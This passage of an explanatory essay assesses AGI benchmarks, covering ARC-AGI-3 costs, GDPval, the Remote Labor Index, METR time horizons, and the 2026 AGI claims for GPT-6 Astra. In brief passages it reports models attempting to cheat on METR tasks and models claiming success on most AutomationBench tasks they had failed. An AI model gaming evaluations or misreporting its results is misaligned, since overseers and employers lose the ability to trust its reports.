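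The leading models rank differently in the two conditions. Claude Fable 5.2 is about eleven points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the Standard harness and about two points behind it with the adapter. Gemini 4 Argon is 31 points behind Fable 5.2 in the Standard harness but almost ties with it when both use the adapter. With the adapter, the best models are so close to full marks that the remaining differences mean little. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored slightly higher at "high" effort (99.9 per cent) than at "max" (98.6).

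The offline competition shows that many other things can raise a score. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, started from an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and compressed it to run on a single graphics card. The agents test guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. Frieder also trained some of the model's weights further on records of how such agents had behaved, though not on the test games. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, higher than GPT-6 Astra's score in the Standard harness. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result. For an engineer deciding what to build next, this list of components is much more useful than the score.

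### Few actions at a high price

By the foundation's measure, Astra learns these games faster than people. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they eventually won. The leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as a person.

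Astra was much less efficient than people when efficiency is measured in dollars. Its run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed, which is about $12.78 per attempted game before the bonus. ARC Prize's account doesn't give a price per game for Astra, but there are only 110 games outside the public set. Even if the run covered all of them, each game cost $171, about 13 times the human figure before the bonus.

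ARC Prize suggests that energy is a better comparison, and calculates that a human brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game. Comparing that with Astra's retail price makes the person look misleadingly cheap, because the price also covers chips, buildings and profit. The fee is the fairer figure for anyone deciding whether to hire a person or a model. A scientist comparing how brains and computers learn would need to know how much electricity Astra used.

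A run with more thinking was sometimes cheaper, because thinking before each move can prevent hundreds of wasted moves, which also cost money. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and cost $26,098 at maximum effort, but scored 35.2 per cent and cost $49,791 with reasoning set to "none".

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". It also says that it includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Both of Astra's headline runs exceeded that limit.

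If systems are judged by cost, much simpler ones deserve attention. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain each puzzle. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is poor by current standards, but each attempt cost $0.000035, so a dollar would pay for more than 28,000 of them.

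Neither actions nor dollars per run include what a system learned before the test, which was the resource Chollet worried about most. A language model has trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Core knowledge is supposed to make that advantage irrelevant, since facts about history don't help with a maze, but practice on similar mazes would help. ARC Prize had published 25 sample games, and players and programs had submitted nearly a million scorecards on them by April. A company could also generate thousands of games in the same style and train a model on those. Chollet's objection to skill gained from large amounts of data therefore applies to his own benchmark, because outsiders can't tell how much of this practice any company did or how unfamiliar the games were to Astra.

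Some researchers avoid the problem by training models from scratch. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model in an hour and a half on only about a thousand ARC puzzles. It solved 44 per cent of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. He considers the benchmark still unsolved if one counts training data. His model got only 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that another model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, reached 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in this year's competition.

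Under Chollet's formula, Vakde's model might well rank above Astra because it has very little prior knowledge or experience, yet hardly anyone would call it more intelligent. Chollet could answer that his measure averages over a wide range of tasks, and that a model that can only solve grid puzzles would score close to zero on the rest. That is a good answer, but it makes the ranking depend again on the range of tasks, which one kind of puzzle or game can't represent.

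### What full marks leave open

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It presents each benchmark as a measure of the remaining gap, so a system that fails at something people find easy is not yet AGI, but one that passes may still have other gaps. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It repeated this in September, when OpenAI's executives were talking about an AGI era, while calling Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation.

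The designers list several limits. Each game has a narrow format and a fixed goal, and its world is deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. One careful experiment is enough to establish a rule. A new employee who sees an approach work on one customer has learned much less, because the next customer may react differently. Games also end within a session, so they don't test whether a system remembers what it learned months earlier.

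These benchmarks wear out quickly, which is a problem for anyone who wants a lasting target. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 less than two, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months. Goldfeder and colleagues hoped that a definition of intelligence based on learning would spare researchers an ever-growing list of benchmarks, but so far each success has led to another edition.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it targets the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. ARC Prize had written in September that it was looking for ways to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design. Its team thinks AI has now shown that it can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally, and cites the recent proofs about fluid flow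 and the Riemann hypothesis.

Solving stated problems may be hard to separate from invention, since a proof that mathematicians failed to find for more than a century probably contains some new ideas. Scoring open-ended tasks will be even harder, because they have no fixed endpoint and somebody will have to judge which inventions are worth having. In a level of tu93, by contrast, testers can count the moves that people needed to reach the exit.

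## Tests of paid work

Tests built from paid jobs use work that employers have already judged worth paying for, instead of invented puzzles. Wages can also be used to weight the tasks.

Nils Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's game with an employment test, which measures the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. He argued for building general systems that people could teach, much as they train a new employee, rather than writing a separate program for each job. The sample jobs on one of his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the employment test as harder than earning a university degree.

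OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard, since a system must outperform people, not just do their jobs acceptably. But this applies only to "most" economically valuable work, and the charter doesn't specify whether "most" is measured in jobs, hours or wages. US statistics give wages for 831 occupations. Testing a machine on all of them would be extremely expensive, so researchers test a sample.

### GDPval: from occupations to a score

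OpenAI's own sample is GDPval, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, built in four steps:

1. They chose the occupations. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. Within each sector, they took the occupations with the largest total pay among those that people do mainly on a computer. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers earn $3 trillion a year.
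2. They hired experts with at least four years' experience in these occupations. The average was 14 years.
3. The experts wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work by a professional. There are 1,320 tasks, and they take an expert about seven hours on average.
4. Other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with a model's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie. A comparison took more than an hour.

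*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The model gets the client's request and a price list, and has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online and deliver a spreadsheet.

The main score is the share of comparisons that a model wins or ties on a subset of 220 tasks. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6 per cent. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Two human judges agreed only 71 per cent of the time. They may also sometimes have guessed which work came from a machine, because the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

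By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent, with 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties. OpenAI did not include GDPval in the results it published with GPT-6 Astra that September. Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares models only with each other, so its ratings don't measure how often a model's work matches a professional's. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first on that list in June, with a rating of 1,890.

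A high score also saves less time than it seems to. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times as fast as an expert, but somebody has to check the result and redo it if it isn't good enough. An expert needed 404 minutes for an average task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and succeeded 39 per cent of the time, so the expected total is:

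4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) = 360 minutes

That makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as when working alone. With GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time, the expert would have been slower than when working alone. On the same assumptions, a success rate of 74 per cent would make the expert about 1.8 times as fast. Even a model that never failed would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing its work takes time.

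### The Remote Labor Index: work that clients had bought

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI, takes most of its tasks from real freelance work. The researchers collected 550 past projects from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork, discarded many and added some from elsewhere, ending up with 240. The projects include product designs, architectural drawings, animated films, music and games. On average, they took professionals 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

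An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six projects, or 2.5 per cent. Many failures were basic. Across all the agents, about 18 per cent of deliverables had corrupted files and 36 per cent were incomplete. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

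The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much higher rates for newer models: 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent (about 38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the improvement to July 2026 and gives the top rate as 16.1 per cent.

Some of this improvement came from the harness. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft until the first had fixed it. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with the usual $50, because it costs more to run. At $150, a client would save little on a typical $200 project. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had similar tools, so Fable 5's lead over them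 probably reflects differences between the models as well as its larger budget.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. The agent ranked the AI models correctly but passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human judges did. One of these projects shows how a judge can be fooled. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model in design software to see this, and AI agents often lack the skill to do so.

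### Why one test gave 74 per cent and the other 4

In February 2026 the best scores were 74 per cent on GDPval and 4 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare a machine's work with a professional's and count ties as successes, so differences in scoring can't explain most of the gap.

The kind of work is a better explanation. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, which usually produce documents or spreadsheets. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of work with pictures, video, sound and 3D models, which language models handle less well. The agents also used Linux computers, which don't run professional design programs such as Photoshop, so they had to use less capable substitutes.

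Projects in the Remote Labor Index also take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, but length seems to affect models' success less than the kind of work does. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer, but on the Remote Labor Index they succeeded at least as often on long projects as on short ones. For example, current models can't transcribe a tune that a skilled musician can write down quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

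So neither figure is an estimate of how much paid work machines can do. Brand and Burnham think both names are too broad, because remote labour includes far more than the index covers, and GDP has many more sources than GDPval covers. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but mainly for isolated tasks rather than whole jobs.

### Automatic marking: Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench

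Human judges are slow and expensive, so two tests from 2026 use tasks that a program can mark. For *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), more than 250 experts submitted projects they had already completed. The test has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, including tasks such as laying out a circuit board or turning a company's annual report into structured financial data. Often the agent must meet one requirement to score anything, and is then scored on quality. If an agent plans the path of a cutting tool, for example, it scores zero if the tool collides with something, however accurate the rest of the path is.

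Because the test is marked automatically, it can include only tasks whose results a program can check. Sun and colleagues would accept a task to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original, but they would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because no program could check whether the result was good. The test therefore leaves out much of the work in which people have to decide what to make.

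OpenAI reported a score of 59.3 per cent for Astra on *Agents' Last Exam*. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's page for the test shows that this is an average including partial credit, and that Astra fully completed 34.2 per cent of the tasks. On the revised set of 122 tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Astra fully completed 42.6 per cent and scored 73.1 per cent with partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 completed slightly more tasks, 43.4 per cent, but scored lower, at 71.6 per cent, so the two measures rank these models differently. Gemini 4 Carbon came first on both, with 45.9 and 77.4 per cent.

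The analysis of failures may be more useful to an engineer than the score. Sun and colleagues examined the tasks that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, had failed, and found that about three quarters of the failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They concluded that the main problem was a lack of specialised knowledge and that the agent often wrote a quick script where a professional would have used the proper software.

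*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents in simulated versions of 47 business applications, including email, calendars and customer databases. Shepard and Salimans work for Zapier, which sells software that connects such applications. In one task, two meetings overlap, and the agent has to look up the company's rules on which has priority, rename the other as rescheduled, and post a summary with both meeting numbers. A program then checks whether the right information is in the right places, and the benchmark gives no partial credit.

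The best model at launch in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI reports 41.4 per cent for Astra, compared with 31.4 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 18.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large advance. However, Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder if models completed them too easily, for instance by adding irrelevant records and misleading names, so the score does not mean that Astra can do 41 per cent of office administration. On a separate set of simple tasks, even the small model Haiku 4.5 scored 97 per cent.

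Models with similar scores on AutomationBench can have quite different abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6 per cent, almost the same as Opus 4.7, but failed 71 per cent of the tasks that Opus completed. A business choosing between them would need to know which tasks each can complete.

### METR's time horizon

The research organisation METR reports how long a task a system can do, instead of a percentage. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

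1. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. The AI system attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and finds the point where it crosses 50 per cent.

Suppose a system succeeds at 84 per cent of 15-minute tasks, 70 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 30 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Its time horizon is four hours. The measure uses only the time a human takes to do each task, so the system itself might finish a four-hour task in 20 minutes or work on it all day.

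The horizon has grown from about two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about two hours for OpenAI's o3 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Doubling every seven months is growth of a little more than threefold a year. The essay *METR Time Horizons* calculates from METR's revised data that the recent pace is closer to tenfold a year.

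The best models are now close to the limit of what the test can measure. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected such attempts more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

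The time horizon also covers a small part of paid work. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other fields to differ enormously. The method doesn't work on the Remote Labor Index, because success there doesn't fall as tasks get longer. METR adds that its human times are for people new to the project. A programmer who already knows the company's code may need much less than eight hours for an "eight-hour" task.

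### Counting jobs or counting wages

Once a tester has a pass rate for each job, somebody still has to combine them. Suppose an economy has three jobs:

| Job | Share of all wages | Machine's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 40% |
| Second | 20% | 90% |
| Third | 10% | 90% |

The result of a test of paid work can depend on how the jobs are weighted. For example, a machine might score 40 per cent on a job that accounts for 70 per cent of wages, and 90 per cent on two other jobs that account for 20 and 10 per cent. If every job counts equally, the machine scores 73.3 per cent overall. If each job counts in proportion to its wages, it scores 55 per cent. With a pass mark of 70 per cent, the machine would count as generally intelligent under the first weighting but not the second.

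GDPval uses both methods at different stages. Total wages determine which occupations are covered, but the 220 tasks behind the main score include five from each occupation, so a large occupation affects the score no more than a small one.

Mazeika and colleagues published the number of projects each agent completed and what those projects had originally cost:

| Agent | Projects completed | Value of those projects |
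|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 |

Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5, but their total value was lower. Each completed only four or five, so this is weak evidence about which does the work better. The table also shows that the agents completed the cheaper projects. Manus completed 2.5 per cent of the projects but earned only 1.2 per cent of the $143,991 available.

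The choice of weights matters less if machines improve at most jobs together. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks from US job descriptions. They found that AI mostly improved gradually across many tasks rather than suddenly at a few. But they included only text-based tasks that language models could attempt, so their results don't show whether AI is improving in the same way at roofing or cleaning.

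### What a price leaves out

Wages and fees are only one way to estimate how useful work is. A test weighted by wages would count a nanny's childcare but not the same care given by a parent, who earns nothing for it. It would also give more weight to a service for rich customers than to an equally helpful one for poor customers, because the rich can pay more.

Responsibility for mistakes is also hard to include in these tests. Other experts who reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost on GDPval rated about 3 per cent of its failures as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. The score counts such a failure the same as a slightly less detailed report. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost calculations leave out the damage from such mistakes. An employer also needs to know when work has gone wrong. On AutomationBench, models reported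 success on most of the tasks they failed. Opus 4.7 did so in 72 per cent of its failures and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91 per cent.

The tests also leave out much of what makes long projects difficult. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index provide complete instructions at the start and mark a single final result. Real clients change their minds, and employees have to find out what their managers want. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and other work that requires dealing with clients or colleagues. Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to less than half their length on average by removing some of the background. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

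Finally, jobs change once machines can do part of them. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of repeating what people did. Brand and Burnham expect workers to spend more time planning, delegating and checking as AI takes over carrying out tasks. A test based on last year's jobs would contain few of these new tasks.

Prices change too, which creates a problem for the charter's definition. In the example with three jobs, suppose the machine makes the second and third so cheap that spending on each falls by nine tenths, while spending on the first stays the same. For every $100 spent before, $73 is now spent, $70 of it on the first job. Weighted by the new spending, the machine's score falls from 55 to 42 per cent, although it is just as capable as before. Fixing the weights at an earlier year's prices would avoid this, but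 someone would have to choose the year.

Mazeika and colleagues define "autoflation" as the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing a fixed set of 240 projects. It works like a price index for a fixed basket of groceries. It measures savings on existing work well, but it can't show what people would buy if that work became nearly free.

### When the definition settles money

Under a former clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, achieving AGI would have ended Microsoft's rights to the technology. Because income depended on whether AGI existed, OpenAI had a reason to announce it early and Microsoft had a reason to deny it.

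The reported test of about $100 billion in profits was easier for a court to apply than "most economically valuable work", but it was a poor measure of what a system can do because profits also depend on competition. If three companies developed equally capable systems and cut prices to win customers, all three might miss the target, while a single company with a much narrower product could reach it. The test also required only that OpenAI's systems be capable of generating those profits, so the two sides might have had to agree on a forecast.

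The later plan for an independent expert panel dealt with the conflict of interest by giving neither company the final say on a question worth billions to both. But the panel would still have needed to decide which tasks to count, how much weight to give each, and how well the machine had to do them.

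## From a score to a verdict: the claims made for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the head of the chip company Nvidia both used the word AGI for GPT-6 Astra. Testers had by then scored the model on dozens of benchmarks, so few people disputed that it could do a great deal, but there was disagreement over whether those results justified the word "general".

### What Brockman and Huang said

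Greg Brockman, the more cautious of the two, told reporters at the launch briefing on 3 September that people might one day see Astra as the arrival of AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether the model qualifies. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler takes this as an admission that AGI is now a marketing term.

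Brockman came closer to giving a criterion in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that this hadn't happened. He cared more about whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs than about whether it does so by changing its weights or by writing notes to itself. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

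Jensen Huang of Nvidia was blunter, posting on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". *'AGI Has Arrived'* (Kanchwala) reports that Huang pointed to the rapid progress of AI and to the Nvidia hardware used in training Astra. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that he first gave the number of chips as 300,000, then deleted that post and wrote 100,000. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) mentions 400,000 more on the way. These figures show how much computing power OpenAI bought, but they don't measure what the model can do.

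It was also Huang's second such announcement of the year, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, which, if true, means Astra can't have brought it about in September. The test Fridman had offered him, according to Fortune (2026), was whether an AI could start a technology business and build it into one worth $1 billion.

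### How the critics answered

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, replied on 10 September that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It then compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Turing's game to benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars, and noted that none of these tests is generally accepted.

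Within hours of the launch, Gary Marcus called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He was pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of the games it plays, an approach he had long argued for. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability is, which nobody outside OpenAI knew. He expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. He labelled all of this "VERY tentative", and complained that enthusiasts but not sceptics had been given an early look at the model.

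Marcus was much harsher about Huang's post. Forrester quotes him as saying that it offered "no evidence and no definitions" and that Huang was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester also criticizes Marcus, who had helped to develop the AGI Score but challenged Astra with the much harder tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. This is a fair criticism of Marcus's choice of test, but it doesn't support Huang, who hadn't chosen a test.

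To get from a score to the verdict that a system is generally intelligent, four things have to be true:

1. The score is accurate.
2. The tasks represent the ability that the tester names.
3. The ability carries over to tasks that nobody tested.
4. The abilities add up to general intelligence, in one system.

### Whether the score is accurate

A score can be too high because the model was exposed to the questions before the test. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* gives an example from early 2025. OpenAI's o3 solved more than a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, but OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and had access to the test data.

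OpenAI had the same worry about Astra's result on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5. Both models might have read about the older vulnerabilities during training, so OpenAI built a new version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on it and Sol 5.5.

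The new vulnerabilities may have been harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't prove that the first score came from memory. It does show that a score of 100 per cent on one list still left much of the skill to be learned. Astra's lead over the other model grew from 21.5 points to 33.5, and during the test Astra found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had known about.

OpenAI reports the best result at any reasoning setting, which can also inflate a score. Suppose a model's true score is 60 at each of five settings, and luck typically moves a result by about 2 points. The best of the five will then average a little over 62. This error is small compared with Astra's lead over Sol in most tests, but Astra and Claude Fable 5 are only 0.2 points apart on the main set of FrontierCode, a programming benchmark.

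Few benchmark designers give readers the means to judge such gaps. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review by Andrew Bean and co-authors, examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

Some of Astra's results were new, so it can't have remembered them. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240. Astra helped to lower it to 186. This is better evidence of mathematical ability than its score of 97.6 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath. To calculate a success rate, though, we would need to know how many open problems Astra had tried.

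### Whether the tasks represent the ability

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2021 paper by Deborah Raji and co-authors, argues that an accurate score may still measure something narrower than the test's name suggests. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum turns out to be a few rooms of arbitrary objects, with a door marked "everything else" that leads outside. The paper compares it with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language exercises. Researchers had built both for limited purposes and then treated progress on them as progress in vision or language understanding in general.

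Bean and co-authors found much the same problem four years later. About half of the benchmarks they reviewed were meant to measure abilities, such as reasoning, for which the designers had no clear or agreed definition. Researchers can't tell whether a set of puzzles covers reasoning until they have decided what reasoning includes.

OpenAI's launch tables list these scores for Astra under "Computer Use": 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, 72.6 on OSWorld 2.0 and 92.7 on ScreenSpot-Pro. All three tests involve using a computer, but a reader would judge Astra's ability differently depending on which score they looked at. The OSWorld figure also includes partial credit and comes from a subset of tasks that work without the internet, which most people who use a computer at work rely on.

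The choice of test can change which model seems more intelligent. OpenAI opens its announcement by calling Astra the world's most intelligent model, but in the announcement's own table, Astra scores 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0 per cent.

ARC-AGI is the benchmark whose name most strongly suggests a test of general intelligence. The computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News in 2025 that there was nothing general about the first version: "It's so specific and weird." The games in the third version require more of the systems being tested, but they too share a single format.

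### Whether the ability carries over

Testers can generalise from a sample if they draw it at random. Suppose they pick 100 tasks from a large collection and a system passes them all. A system that would fail 3 per cent of the whole collection would pass all 100 only about one time in twenty, so the true failure rate is probably below 3 per cent. This reasoning applies only to the collection they sampled, so 100 passes on one country's tax returns would not support the same conclusion about another country's.

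People often infer broader ability from a test score, which is usually safe when a person took the test but has often failed with language models. Science News describes one study in which GPT-4 seemed to beat doctors at diagnosis, while more detailed work found that comparable models did far worse than doctors when the test resembled real practice. David Rein, a researcher at METR, said that benchmark results were reasonable for comparing models but revealed little about what the models could do in the world.

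Those examples are from early 2025, and models have improved enormously since. Astra's result on the new vulnerabilities is some evidence that its abilities carry over better than its predecessors' did. Brockman said in the Stratechery interview that OpenAI's staff had spent months writing instructions to show their models how the company does things, and found that a number of these now make Astra's work worse because it finds better methods by itself. That is what one would expect from a system that generalises, but it is an anecdote, and Brockman has a commercial interest in Astra.

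Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra himself, was less impressed. He told Musser that it only did things he could do on his own, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is an odd objection to calling Astra generally intelligent, because a machine that could do whatever Goertzel can do, at greater speed, would satisfy most definitions of AGI. His remark presumably covers only the work he gave it, so it doesn't settle Marcus's question about robustness. To answer that question, someone would have to give Astra many ordinary, untidy jobs that OpenAI did not help choose, and publish both the failures and the successes.

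### Whether the abilities add up, in one system

AGI Society warns that capabilities demonstrated by several systems are not necessarily capabilities of Astra, a distinction that is easy to miss when a company announces several achievements in one week. A hospital can treat almost any illness, though no single doctor there could. OpenAI disclosed its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, while the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. If the proof is right, it is strong evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it came from a more capable, unreleased model, and OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and check it.

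One could reply that users care about what the models can do together. If OpenAI put both models behind one interface and sent each request to the right one, users would have a system with both sets of abilities, and it would be reasonable to test that system as a whole. But then the claim should be about the combination, and nobody had made that claim, since Huang's was about Astra.

The same caution applies to Astra's own scores, which came from different setups. OpenAI ran ExploitBench without the safeguards on the public version, which refuses to write even a demonstration attack. The 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 came from a harness with OpenAI's own settings. For FrontierCode, OpenAI added an instruction to keep the code tidy. Each choice has sensible reasons, and the underlying model is the same throughout, but no ordinary customer at launch could use a single version of Astra that had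 earned every score on the list.

Even a complete set of scores for one system wouldn't settle how good it has to be, or at how many things, to count as generally intelligent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates the two questions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, he told Musser, were barely articulate but general, because users could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig wrote that AGI had already arrived. On this view Astra is certainly general, as was every chatbot for years before it. The weakness of this view is that a system can take any request and still fail to give a usable answer, so most other definitions add a minimum standard of performance.

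### The strongest case for yes

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra, that machines had already reached human-level intelligence. They point out that we infer other people's intelligence from what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads for real understanding, and grow more confident as the evidence accumulates. They think machines deserve the same treatment, and that critics often hold machines to standards no person could meet. In their view, general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, or a mind that works like a human one.

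Much of the criticism of Astra is open to the reply that humans would fail the same standard. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than us, would have read far less and would learn much better. Humans can't meet that standard, because it requires learning much better than humans do. The Marcus and Brundage list has a similar problem if critics treat it as a minimum, since hardly anyone could do eight of its ten tasks.

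Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue the opposing case in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a short response they published in *Nature*. They object that claims of this kind confuse benchmark performance, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility, which they regard as the historical core of the idea.

Chen and colleagues have a good answer to critics who demand abilities that only geniuses have, but a weaker one to critics who demand abilities that almost any adult has, such as remembering next month what a colleague explained today. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories, which illustrates that one ability is a weaker sign of another in a machine than in a person. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more direct evidence from a machine than from a person, without requiring the machine to be better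 than us.

### Astra against the definitions

Once AGI is defined, evidence could support or refute the claim that Astra is AGI. In the table, "untested" means that the published results don't settle the matter.

| Definition or test | What it requires | Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks | Met | Models of 2023 already met it |
| Chen and colleagues | Human-level breadth and competence, judged as we judge people | Met | They held that earlier models met it |
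| Turing | Interrogators can't tell it from a person | Untested | Earlier GPT models passed |
| ARC Prize | Learns any skill a human can, as efficiently | Untested | Near-perfect on one set of games, with OpenAI's settings |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | At least the median of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks | Untested | No standard list of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 per cent on ten areas of ability | Untested | Published scores stop at GPT-5 |
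| OpenAI charter | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Untested | No comparison with people on a representative sample of work |
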